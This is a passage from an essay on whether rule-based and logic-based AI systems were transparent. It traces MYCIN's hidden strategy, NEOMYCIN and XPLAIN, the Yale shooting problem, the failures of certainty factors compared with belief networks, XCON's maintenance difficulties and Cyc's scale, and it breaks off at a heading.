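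Explanations also have no obvious stopping point. Most people are satisfied with "tetracycline stains children's teeth", but a chemist might ask how the drug binds to the bone, and the answer leads into the theory of chemical bonding. Clancey concluded that a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows, and that it often appeals to a more general idea instead of a finer mechanism. In his example, a rule linking a low white blood cell count to *E. coli* makes sense once someone says that the low count is a form of weakened immunity, which allows infection by bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body.

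MYCIN's format also made very different kinds of statement look alike. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN team's book, lists several that all become plain if-then rules. One is a definition (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods), another is a causal claim (streptomycin can make people deaf), and a third is a coincidence (one hospital happens to see more *E. coli* infections in left-handed people). An auditor would trust these to very different degrees, especially if the program moved to another hospital, but couldn't tell them apart from the if-then form alone.

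### What the order of the rules concealed

The order of conditions in a MYCIN rule mattered, although in logic "A and B" means the same as "B and A". Rule 535, on alcoholism, had five conditions: the infection was meningitis, the evidence was only circumstantial, the meningitis was bacterial, the patient was over 17, and the patient was an alcoholic. Several of these conditions described the patient and also, through their position, controlled what the program did next. Because meningitis came before bacteria, MYCIN established the kind of infection before narrowing down the cause. The age condition came before the one about alcoholism so that users would not have to answer questions about a small child's drinking.

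Clancey found a sensible diagnostic plan in the order of the conditions in MYCIN's rules. MYCIN established whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether it was bacterial, and then which bacteria to treat. The plan was recorded nowhere else, so the program could follow it but not describe it. Clancey had to reconstruct it by drawing diagrams.

MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected the order in which people had typed them in. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a preprint of the same study, calls this order "completely arbitrary". One patient's physician had to answer, in sequence, whether the patient had undergone surgery, had undergone neurosurgery, lived in a crowded environment, drank heavily, had caught the infection in hospital, showed signs of a throat or an ear infection,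 had lost their spleen or had burns. A medical student watching this would look for the reasoning behind the sequence, but there was none in the order of the rules.

So a reader faced two orderings that looked the same on the page. One carried medical judgement and the other carried nothing.

This became a practical problem when Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The rules came from experts, were written in near-English and gave good advice. GUIDON could recite them, but it couldn't tell a student why a rule was true or why an expert would ask one question before another. *Major Lessons* reports that the team had assumed a knowledge base good enough for solving problems would be good enough for teaching, which "turned out to be false".

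GUIDON is the strongest evidence in this part of the dispute because the experiment could have had the opposite result. If the rules had contained the experts' understanding, a tutor that presented them in a sensible order should have conveyed it. Teaching is a demanding test, since an auditor who already knows medicine needs less explanation than a student does. But the preprint reports that people other than the original authors also found the rules hard to modify, and any readable system ought to support that kind of maintenance.

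### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing material into three kinds, which he illustrated with Rule 543.

*Strategy* is the plan for what to pursue and when. An expert who suspects bacterial meningitis first asks whether anything, such as a weakened immune system, widens the usual list of causes. The same plan would suit many other diseases because it does not mention steroids or bacteria.

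*Structure* is the set of classifications that connects the plan to medicine. It places steroids among the things that compromise a host, and *E. coli*, *Klebsiella* and *Pseudomonas* among the gram-negative rods, which are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN's rules used such groupings constantly without stating them, and its knowledge base did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

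*Support* is the reason the rule holds. In this case, steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria normally found in the body.

*Explaining reasoning*, Southwick's 1991 review of the field, compares three kinds of explanation a program could give when diagnosing a car whose engine has died. A trace of the rules gives "You told me that the engine spluttered", followed by the rule that connects spluttering to the fuel filter. An explanation of strategy is that the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. A causal explanation is that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor. Only the causal explanation would help a driver check a diagnosis they doubted. Southwick writes that "shallow rules give shallow explanations" in systems such as MYCIN, which offered traces of their rules.

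### Putting the reasons back

Clancey tried to fix this with NEOMYCIN, which reworked MYCIN's rules to make their strategy and structure explicit. It stored the medical facts in hierarchies of diseases and findings, and the diagnostic plan in separate, general "metarules", such as "if there are unusual causes, then pursue them". For bacterial meningitis, the program applied this metarule by looking up which organisms the hierarchy listed as unusual causes and investigating each one. This design let the program describe its plan to users. In Southwick's example, a user asks why it matters whether Mary has been in hospital recently, and the program replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into her past medical history.

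This was a real but incomplete gain. Nobody had justified the order of some of NEOMYCIN's metarules, because the researchers had no theory of which should come first. Clancey also compared a range of expert systems in 1983 and found that none of them represented support, the knowledge that justifies a rule.

William Swartout's XPLAIN, from 1981, dealt with support by changing how people built the program. As Southwick describes it, the designers wrote a model of the subject's facts and causes and a set of general principles about how to do things, rather than the working rules themselves. Another program, called the Writer, started from the top-level goal and split it into smaller and smaller steps by applying the principles to the model. It recorded every split, and XPLAIN drew its explanations from that record.

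The tetracycline rule illustrates the difference this could make, though the details here are invented. The designers would enter the facts that tetracycline binds to growing teeth and that this stains them, along with the principle that, before recommending a drug, a program should check whether the patient belongs to a group it harms. The Writer would generate the age check from these. If a student asked about the check, the program could trace it back to the stained teeth, which would be the true reason for the check. But someone still has to know the cause and enter it, which Clancey's physicians had found so hard.

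By 1993 Clancey had come to doubt that a rule has one correct justification to discover. In the retrospective *Notes* he says he would now call such a justification a design rationale, an account of why the people who maintain a model changed it, given what had gone wrong with the earlier version. Any number of rationales for or against the same rule are possible as circumstances change. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought a better label would be "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

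He also concluded that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of a community. This fits the evidence well, since a paediatrician and a computer scientist could both read the tetracycline rule, but only the paediatrician found it clear. His conclusion weakens any claim that rules are inherently transparent. Rules and networks still differ in transparency, though, because physicians shared the vocabulary of most of MYCIN's rules, while no profession had a word for what unit B in the loan network computes.

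### Whether explanations helped anyone

MYCIN's designers assumed that physicians would not take advice from a program they could not question. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, published in 1981, tested whether physicians agreed. They collected questionnaires from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing, and the other 61 came from a random sample of 149 doctors connected with Stanford's medical school. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2:

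| Requirement | Average rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Explains its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 1 |
| Is portable and available at any time | 1.14 | 2 |
| Displays an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 3 |
| Displays common sense | 0.75 | 6 |
| Never makes an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | 13 |
| Never makes an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 14 |

The physicians whom Teach and Shortliffe surveyed wanted explanation more than anything else on the list and did not insist on perfection. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. The survey is good evidence of what these doctors said they wanted, but it did not record their behaviour. Most of the sample had chosen to attend a computing course, and the question did not distinguish a list of rules from a medical reason. MYCIN's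 own record could not settle the matter either, because the planned trial on hospital wards never took place.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared three kinds of explanation much like those in Clancey's scheme, namely traces, justifications and accounts of strategy. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing that offered all three. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey's diagnosis, since MYCIN could not provide justifications, but the study was a small laboratory experiment.

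In another experiment, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that the presence or absence of justifications influenced most of the users' ratings, including how easy they thought the system was to use. A justification doesn't make a program easier to operate, so their ratings probably partly reflected general goodwill. The experiment also found that having to press even a single key might affect whether people looked at an explanation, and physicians using MYCIN had to type WHY to get one.

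All these studies measured what people wanted, accepted or liked. An explanation that raises acceptance is useful if the advice is right and harmful if it is wrong, and the reported results don't show that users with explanations caught more of the system's mistakes. Southwick warned that some explanations leave users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it. For an argument about safety, the ability to refute a conclusion matters most, and these studies barely examined it.

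### Borrowed meaning

Readers can also feel that they understand a program because its parts have familiar names. The computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked such naming in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). In a passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise. McDermott suggested that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince anyone that it understands.

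*Truly Part of You* repeats another of McDermott's examples, a diagram in which a link marked IS-A connects HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program works as before, but the claim that happiness is a G1073 no longer looks like knowledge.

Nilsson had used the same renaming trick to show that a machine's deductions do not depend on the names. McDermott's uncomfortable point is that if the names make no difference to what the program does, they are poor evidence of what it will do. A reader who sees the word "steroids" in Rule 543 thinks of what they know about steroids, but the program has only the handful of rules that contain that symbol.

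John McCarthy once exploited such a gap in MYCIN. According to *Major Lessons*, he entered a culture from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and the program accepted it. Amniotic fluid surrounds a fetus in the womb, and MYCIN had a rule that male patients are not pregnant. But apparently no rule connected pregnancy to amniotic fluid, though any reader would have assumed the connection.

Programs whose symbols have few connections to anything do worst on McDermott's test. Many of MYCIN's symbols did better than HAPPINESS, because the hospital defines a laboratory result such as a white cell count independently of the program, so someone could check whether the entry was true. Mistaking a symbol's name for its definition becomes more dangerous the further the symbol is from anything people can measure.

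### A gun that unloads itself

McDermott also helped deal the logicists a more serious blow, in a case where nobody could blame vague names or missing reasons. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), he and Steve Hanks, both then at Yale, reported that the new nonmonotonic logics did not yield the conclusions their designers expected. Their example became known as the Yale shooting problem.

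A man, usually called Fred, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits a moment and shoots him. Is Fred dead? A common way of writing the story uses four axioms, where *s* is any situation, *f* any fact and *e* any event:

1. Fred is alive at the start: Holds(alive, S0)
2. After loading, the gun is loaded: Holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3. Shooting a loaded gun kills Fred, and this is an exception to the rule that things stay as they are: Holds(loaded, s) → Exception(alive, shoot, s) ∧ ¬Holds(alive, result(shoot, s))
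4. Without an exception, a fact survives an event: Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Exception(f, e, s) → Holds(f, result(e, s))

The fourth axiom removes the need for many separate ones, such as that waiting doesn't unload a gun or that loading a gun doesn't kill anyone. To make it useful, the logic minimizes exceptions to it. It rules out any version of events if another version fits the axioms with only some of the same exceptions and no new ones.

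In the expected version, loading makes the gun loaded. Nothing exceptional happens during the wait, so the gun stays loaded (axiom 4). The shot then kills Fred (axiom 3), which is the only exception in the sequence.

The exception could instead happen earlier, if the gun somehow stops being loaded during the wait. Axiom 3 then has no effect, because it applies only to loaded guns. Fred was alive before the shot and no exception ends that, so axiom 4 implies that he survives.

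| | Expected version | Unexpected version |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| Exception in the sequence | Shooting changes "alive" | Waiting changes "loaded" |

Each version has an exception that the other lacks, so the logic cannot rule out either. It implies only that Fred is dead or the gun came unloaded, which is much weaker than the intended conclusion. Hanks and McDermott showed that the same problem arises in more than one logic and with more than one way of representing time.

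An obvious fix is to prefer versions of events in which exceptions happen as late as possible. With this fix, the logic correctly predicts that Fred dies. But suppose a driver parks a car on Monday and finds it gone on Friday. The logic now implies that the car disappeared just before the driver came back, and there is no reason to believe that.

This case is more troubling for transparency than MYCIN. The axioms fit on an index card, every symbol has an agreed meaning, and the method of drawing conclusions has an exact mathematical definition, yet experts in logic did not foresee what would follow. In the terms used earlier, the system was readable but not predictable, and its size was not the reason.

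In the logicists' favour, the problem is specific to nonmonotonic logic. In ordinary first-order logic, an author can add the sentence that a loaded gun stays loaded during a wait, and Fred's death then follows by deduction. But this approach can require a great many such sentences, up to 5,000 for 100 facts and 50 events. The difficulty of avoiding them is part of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist, later showed how to manage with about one axiom per fact, each listing everything that can change that fact, but the author then has to be sure that the list is complete.

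The failure was also unusually easy to study. Hanks and McDermott found it on paper, when, as they noted, hardly anyone had applied these logics to practical problems. Anyone can reproduce it by hand and see which axiom allows the second version. If a neural network wrongly predicted that Fred would survive, there would be no comparable place to look for the cause.

### What the trace was still good for

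Defenders of logic-based AI can answer most of the evidence from MYCIN by saying that MYCIN was not logic-based. *Major Lessons* agrees. MYCIN's only rule of inference was modus ponens, and each of its rules stated a fact for only one particular use, a limitation McCarthy described.

The answer works against some of Clancey's findings. Hiding a strategy in the order of conditions is a fault of pattern-action rules. In a first-order knowledge base, reordering the conditions may change how long a proof takes to find, but it can't change what follows. The answer fails for the tetracycline rule, though. Written as Under8(p) → ¬Prescribe(p, tetracycline), the rule is a well-formed sentence of logic that contains no more information about teeth than MYCIN's version did. Logic would have let the designers record the facts about growing bones in a form that other parts of the program could also use,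 but it would not have made them do so.

Building causal explanations into MYCIN's rules might have made the program worse at diagnosis. Clancey considered rewriting the rules around the steps of an infection but decided against it, because a doctor usually can't observe those steps, such as bacteria traveling from the lungs to the brain. Physicians mostly infer the route after they have the diagnosis, and use the causal story to check that everything fits. The rules that work best may therefore have to be separate from the reasons that explain them, and someone then has to keep the two consistent.

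The defenders' better argument is that MYCIN's trace was thin but true. The history tree recorded the goals and rules as the program used them. If it showed that Rule 543 failed on its fourth condition, the rule had failed there. A separate model that imitates a black box does not offer that assurance, and neither does the reasoning a language model writes out. A true record without reasons is enough for some purposes. A hospital could use it to establish that Smith's physician answered question 23 wrongly, and that this answer alone removed *E. coli* from that line of reasoning.

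The rules' readability also let Clancey find out what they lacked. He went through them one by one, asked what each condition was for and sorted the answers. In a postscript to the study, he credits MYCIN for this, since writing medical knowledge down explicitly allows people to examine and improve it. But he also needed help from the physicians and programmers who had written the rules, who were still available to ask. Turning the rules into NEOMYCIN took many hours of consultation with them.

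## The reply that rule bases became opaque as they grew

Some sceptics reply that expert systems became opaque as they grew, even though each rule stayed legible, because what a rule means usually depends on the rules around it. Anyone who audits a rule base one rule at a time, as Clancey did with MYCIN, assumes that a rule means the same thing however many others surround it. On that assumption, ten thousand rules take longer to read than ten but are no harder to understand.

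### Rules that stand alone

Builders of expert systems called the property modularity. Randall Davis, who worked on such systems in the 1970s and 1980s, wrote that a program is highly modular if people can change any one unit "with no unanticipated change to other functional units". To demonstrate this, he suggested deleting rules from a rule base one after another. The system will often keep behaving reasonably, whereas deleting a procedure from an ordinary program generally cripples it.

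*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), which first appeared in the 1980s, argues that this conflates two claims. Rules are *syntactically* modular if the program still runs when someone adds or deletes one without rewriting the others. They are *semantically* modular if adding or deleting one leaves the others as valid as before. Davis's demonstration supports only the syntactic claim, but understanding one rule without reading the rest requires semantic modularity.

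In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman divides modularity into two principles, detachment and locality, and credits the division to Pearl. If e is true, then under the rule "if e then h", *detachment* means that we may conclude h no matter how we learned that e is true, and *locality* means that we may do so no matter what else we know. Both hold for the rule that parallel lines do not intersect. If we know that two lines are parallel, we can conclude that they do not intersect, no matter who measured them or what colour they are.

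Neither principle is reliable when a rule only makes its conclusion more likely. Heckerman and Horvitz show this with a jelly bean example in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987). A player receives one of three jars at random. One contains a black bean and a white bean, another two white beans, and the third two black beans. The player draws a bean, looks at it, puts it back and draws again.

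If the first bean is black, the chance that this is the mixed jar stays at one in three. If the first bean is white and the second is black, this is certainly the mixed jar. So the rule "if the bean is black, it is the mixed jar" should leave the chance unchanged in the first case and make it certain in the second, but the rule's strength is a single fixed number. The same problem arises whenever two or more pieces of evidence bear on three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. A doctor choosing between several possible diseases is often in roughly that position.

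### Two phone calls and an earthquake

MYCIN's designers attached a certainty factor to each rule, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how far the evidence changes belief in the conclusion. Heckerman tests the method on a longer version of the burglar-alarm story. Dr Watson phones his neighbour Mr Holmes to say that he can hear an alarm from the direction of Holmes's house. Watson is a practical joker. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour despite occasional drinking, reports the alarm too. Three rules cover the situation:

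| If | Then | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| Watson reports an alarm | The alarm sounded | 0.5 |
| Gibbons reports an alarm | The alarm sounded | 0.9 |
| The alarm sounded | There was a burglary | 0.99 |

When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the program combines them as x + y − xy. The two reports give the alarm 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95, because Watson's report moves belief halfway to certainty and Gibbons's report covers nine-tenths of what remains. When one rule's conclusion is the next rule's condition, the program multiplies the factors, so burglary gets 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. Two negative factors combine as x + y + xy, and factors of opposite sign combine as (x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|)).

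Holmes then remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm. He turns on the radio and hears a newscast reporting one. This requires two more rules, from the newscast to an earthquake (0.9998) and from an earthquake to the alarm (0.96).

The newscast gives the alarm a belief of 0.9998 × 0.96 = 0.96. Combining this with the 0.95 from the neighbours gives 0.998, and multiplying by 0.99 gives a belief in burglary of 0.99, up from 0.94 before the news. The news should have lowered belief in a burglary, because the earthquake accounts for the noise.

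Detachment fails here because the rule from alarm to burglary raises belief in a burglary whenever belief in the alarm rises, whatever the reason. It should do so when a neighbour reports the alarm, since the report is an effect of the alarm and the rule is meant for reasoning from effects back to causes. But an earthquake is another possible cause of the alarm, so learning of one should not make a burglary seem more likely. Pearl's general principle is that when we believe more strongly in an effect because we learned of one cause, that should not strengthen our belief in its other causes.

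Reports that share a source cause a similar error. After the Chernobyl disaster, radio, television and newspapers might all report thousands of deaths based on a single phone interview. If each report has a factor of 0.6 (an invented figure), the formula gives 0.94 for the three together, whether they have three independent sources or one.

### Repairing the rules

An obvious patch is to add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a factor of −0.7. With both phone calls and the newscast, the program now gives burglary 0.96, which is still higher than before the newscast. With the newscast alone it gives about 0.83, although an earthquake 200 miles away is not evidence about a burglary if nobody has reported an alarm. Heckerman objects that the rule applies whether or not anyone has phoned, when an earthquake should count against a burglary only if there is an alarm to explain.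 The rule's validity depends on other facts, so locality fails as well.

A patient programmer could get closer by adjusting the number. With −0.95, burglary comes out at 0.76 with the calls and the newscast and at 0.01 with the newscast alone, and both results are roughly right. But the rule base now contains the false statement that earthquakes make burglaries far less likely, which is there only to cancel the effect of two other rules. If Holmes buys an alarm that earthquakes seldom set off, and someone correctly lowers the rule linking earthquakes to the alarm from 0.96 to 0.5, the newscast alone will push burglary down to −0.90. The person who made that change would have had no reason to check the −0.95 rule.

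An accurate repair needs a rule for nearly every combination of evidence. For a simpler case with one phone call and one radio announcement, Heckerman and Horvitz give these rules for burglary, and three more for earthquake:

| Phone call | Announcement | Factor for burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | −0.01 |
| No | No | −0.05 |

Anyone can read these four rules, and they give sensible answers. But none of them states that an earthquake can set off an alarm, which is the one thing a reader needs to know to see why they are right. The number of rules also doubles with each new yes-or-no clue, so ten clues require 1,024 rules. Holmes adds one such clue when he realises that it is April Fools' Day and that he played a prank on his neighbour the year before.

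### The same evening in a belief network

A belief network for the story has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Burglary and earthquake both point to the alarm, the alarm points to each neighbour's report, and earthquake points to the newscast. Heckerman supplies twelve probabilities:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | 0.0003 |
| Alarm, after neither / earthquake only / burglary only / both | 0.01 / 0.2 / 0.95 / 0.96 |
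| Watson reports, if the alarm is silent / sounding | 0.4 / 0.8 |
| Gibbons reports, if the alarm is silent / sounding | 0.04 / 0.4 |
| Newscast, without / with an earthquake | 0.0002 / 0.9 |

The lack of an arrow from burglary to Watson means that a burglary affects his call only by setting off the alarm. Because such arrows are missing, the probability of any complete version of the evening is the product of one entry for each event. To find the chance of a burglary given what Holmes has heard, the program adds up the probabilities of the versions that fit the evidence and calculates what share of that total comes from versions with a burglary.

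If the alarm is sounding, both neighbours report it with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If it is silent, the figure is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016. After a burglary alone, the alarm sounds 95% of the time, so the chance of both reports is 0.95 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.016, or about 0.305. Doing the same for the other cases, and imagining a billion evenings, gives:

| What happened | All evenings | Both neighbours report | Newscast as well |
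|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 999,600,030 | 19,032,385 | 3,806 |
| Earthquake only | 299,970 | 23,038 | 20,734 |
| Burglary only | 99,970 | 30,471 | 6 |
| Both | 30 | 9 | 8 |
| Share with a burglary | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.06% |

The newscast raises the probability that the alarm sounded from 17% to 73% and lowers the probability of a burglary, as common sense requires. With no information about phone calls, the newscast leaves the probability of a burglary at exactly 0.01%, and nobody had to write a rule for either result.

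The comparison is fair to the rules because their certainty factors express nearly the same knowledge as the network's probabilities. Heckerman proved that a certainty factor can be read as a function of the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For λ of at least 1, the factor is (λ − 1)/λ. Watson is twice as likely to call when the alarm is sounding as when it is not, which gives 0.5, and Gibbons is ten times as likely, which gives 0.9. When the network's results for burglary are converted in this way, both methods give 0.94 after the calls. After the newscast about the earthquake, the network gives 0.83 and the rules give 0.99.

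The conversion also shows how readers can misinterpret these factors. A factor of 0.94 for burglary, which looks like near certainty, corresponds here to a probability of 0.16%, because the factor measures a change in belief and burglaries are rare. Heckerman and Horvitz complain that AI researchers often overlooked the difference between a change in belief and the level of belief, so a physician reading MYCIN's rules could easily have missed it too.

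Adding April Fools' Day to the network takes one new node, with its own probability, and one arrow to the phone call, whose table is the only one that changes. This is a weaker sort of modularity, in which a change affects only a node and its direct causes. Each extra yes-or-no cause also doubles the table of the node it points to, so an alarm with ten possible causes would need 1,024 rows unless the designer used a shortcut. With one such shortcut, by Kim and Pearl, the designer can often build the table from simpler probabilities.

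The argument is about what rules can express, and it includes no count of wrong answers from working systems. Heckerman asserts that most real problems violate the assumptions behind certainty factors, which is plausible because two causes with a common effect are very common in medicine. MYCIN's designers had already conceded that many of their rules were not modular in the semantic sense.

### Six thousand rules for configuring computers

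XCON's difficulties had little to do with uncertainty. The program, first called R1, filled in whatever was missing from a customer's order to the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. John McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who wrote R1 (not the Drew McDermott of the Yale shooting problem), says in *The Formative Years* that a typical system had about 90 components. Most of the constraints were definite, such as which disk drive may go in which cabinet.

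Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown over seven years to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. That is about a dozen changed rules every working day. They call XCON's performance satisfactory but say the program was becoming harder to change.

*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) cites the XCON assessment that the rules were hard to understand and modify because they did not specify what job each one was there to do. The wording of individual rules was not the obstacle. A University of Auckland page translates one, about whether a particular disk can go in a cabinet, into something like English.

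Yen and colleagues also blame the way such systems choose between rules. When the stored facts match several rules at once, the program needs a tie-break, and a common one prefers the rule with more conditions. Here is how that can go wrong, in an invented example with two rules:

- A: If a drive needs a place and a cabinet has a free slot, put the drive in the slot.
- B: If a drive needs a place, a cabinet has a free slot and the cabinet has no fan, put a fan in the slot.

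Rule B has more conditions, so the fan goes in first. An engineer then learns that drives need power and adds two conditions to rule A, that the cabinet has a power supply and that the supply has a spare socket. Rule A now has four conditions and rule B has three, so in a cabinet with power and one free slot, the drive takes the slot and the fan is left out. Both rules still read as good advice, and the engineer's correction was right.

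So even when nothing is uncertain, rules can depend on one another if they are instructions and the system must choose which to carry out. The drug dispenser's reviewer found a clash by comparing two clauses. Checking every pair among 6,200 rules would take about 19 million comparisons.

DEC responded with RIME, a new rule-based language in which its engineers began rewriting the program. RIME had developers organise rules by function and by stage of the task, so that the order of work depended less on hidden tie-breaks. The maintainers could then specialise in parts of the product range, which had become too complicated for one person. DEC was still writing the new version when Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier, so their paper is better evidence of the old version's problems than of how well RIME fixed them.

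Jacob and Froscher (1990), in *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems*, describe expert systems in general as typically difficult to change once built. They propose a similar remedy, an algorithm that sorts rules into groups so that programmers can concentrate on the few facts that pass between groups. Anyone changing a rule would mainly need to know its own group. Software engineers ordinarily divide programs into parts with limited connections, and the need to do the same for rules implies that they did not come already divided.

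### How much of the trouble was opacity

XCON's record is evidence against the claim that it became unmanageable. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Engineers could hardly have revised thousands of its rules a year and kept it working if they did not understand it at all. Much of the maintenance work also came from changes to DEC's products, and frequent updates of that kind do not make a rule base opaque any more than they make a price list opaque.

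Still, difficulty of maintenance and opacity overlap. Yen and colleagues write that the rules were difficult to *comprehend* as well as to modify. XCON's rules stayed readable and its steps traceable, but the system became less predictable because people found it hard to foresee what a change would do. That matters for safety because anyone who wants assurance about the next version has to know what the current edits will do.

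Defenders can add that large conventional programs have the same problem. DEC had tried and failed to write one for this task before it turned to McDermott. This seems right, and it suggests that rules are not unusually opaque. But defenders who make this point also concede a good deal, because logic-based programs were supposed to be clearer than other large software.

The best reply is that none of this applies to purely logical rules. Heckerman and Horvitz say that deductive rules are modular in both senses, since a new premise cannot undo a deduction. XCON's rules specified actions, and MYCIN's had certainty factors, so neither system shows what happens when a knowledge base of purely logical sentences grows.

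AT&T's PROSE, which configured telephone equipment, comes closer to a test. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that it faced a rate of change approaching XCON's for some products. Its product knowledge was written as declarative descriptions in a deliberately limited logic, with no "or" and no general "not". These limits let the program classify each new description automatically and detect contradictions, often before anyone ran it.

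Product experts could read the descriptions with a little help from someone who knew the language, and they joined the inspections and corrected misunderstandings. Preparing a factory order by hand had taken seven to fourteen days, but PROSE could do it at the push of a button. This account comes from the system's builders and includes no measured comparison with XCON. Still, it suggests that XCON's trouble came partly from the kind of rule it used, not just the number of rules.

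### Twenty-five million rules of common sense

Telephone equipment is easy to describe in logic because engineers decide what is true of it. Cyc was an attempt to describe in logic everything people take for granted, and it is the nearest anyone has come to McCarthy's general store of facts that any program could use. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and expected to finish in under ten years. Several eminent colleagues had helped him estimate that it would need about a million rules.

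Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reports about a million hand-written axioms on some 100,000 concepts, which took the equivalent of one person working for a century. By 2018 Cyc had 25 million rules and had cost about $200 million, as Lenat told a meeting of expert-system pioneers recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Someone reading one rule every ten seconds as a full-time job would need about 35 years to read them all.

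In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Doug Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argue that Cyc stayed inspectable as it grew. People checked each assertion by hand before adding it, and a software tool flagged existing assertions that seemed to contradict it. Cyc can give the full chain of steps behind every argument it produces, along with the origin of each fact and rule, in stilted but readable English.

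Their example is the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc can reason through a series of statements, any of which a reader can dispute: daughters are children, people love their children, a first step is a significant accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile.

In a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic, such chains did more than MYCIN's traces could. Statistics had linked certain genetic mutations to diseases, but many of the links were noise. Cyc looked for a causal path from each mutation to the disease, through the protein the mutation affects and the reactions that follow. A path might also predict something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patients' records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally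 Goes to Work* (2016) describes another project with the clinic, a Cyc-based program meant to find patients for clinical studies and explain each choice.

But Cyc grew by giving up much of what made logic attractive to people who wanted proofs. Nearly everything it contains is true only by default. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Cyc would conclude that Fred, a Spaniard, speaks Spanish at home because most Spaniards do, then reverse that conclusion on learning that he lives in Vitoria, where most people speak Basque. Cyc's rules therefore lack locality, and the exemption that Heckerman and Horvitz grant to deductive rules does not cover them. Cyc collects arguments for and against each answer and applies further rules to decide which to prefer, and Lenat and Marcus are careful to call the results arguments, not proofs.

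Cyc's developers also gave up consistency across the whole knowledge base. They divided it into contexts, including about 10,000 named ones, so that Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* context but not in the real-world one. This restores some modularity, since a reader can take one context at a time, but every rule's meaning then depends on the context it was placed in.

The team made its largest concession for speed. General deduction over such an expressive language is extremely slow, so they wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that balances chemical equations. The team kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat says in a footnote that over a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that about ten years earlier "we quietly turned the general theorem prover off".

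Cyc kept its trace and its readable sentences despite this, but its conclusions became harder to predict. Someone who knows that a conclusion follows from Cyc's assertions cannot infer that Cyc will reach it, because that depends on which reasoners apply and how much time they have. An auditor must also trust 1,100 separate pieces of code, rather than one small set of inference rules known to be sound, as in Nilsson's logic.

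Later assessments are mostly about whether Cyc worked. Liu, in *Cyc*, calls it the greatest monument to logical AGI (artificial general intelligence) but finds no evidence of general intelligence in it after 40 years. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Liu's summary that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, is far more sympathetic but accepts that many who know of the project consider it a failure. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself.

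These verdicts don't refute Lenat and Marcus on transparency, because a system can be inspectable and still disappoint. Liu's complaint that Cycorp, the company that owned Cyc, was secretive and insular does bear on transparency. The fullest descriptions of how clear Cyc's reasoning was come from Lenat, who built it.

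## The view that logic versus statistics is the wrong dividing line

Some people hold a third view, that a system's transparency depends much less on whether it uses logic or probability than on its size, whether its variables mean something to the people reading it, and what those people want to find out. An auditor would clearly find the belief network for Mr Holmes's burglar alarm, which uses probability and has twelve numbers, easier to check than Cyc, which uses logic and has 25 million rules. The comparison is uneven, though, because Cyc covers common sense and the network covers only the events of one evening.

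### Muehlhauser's doubts

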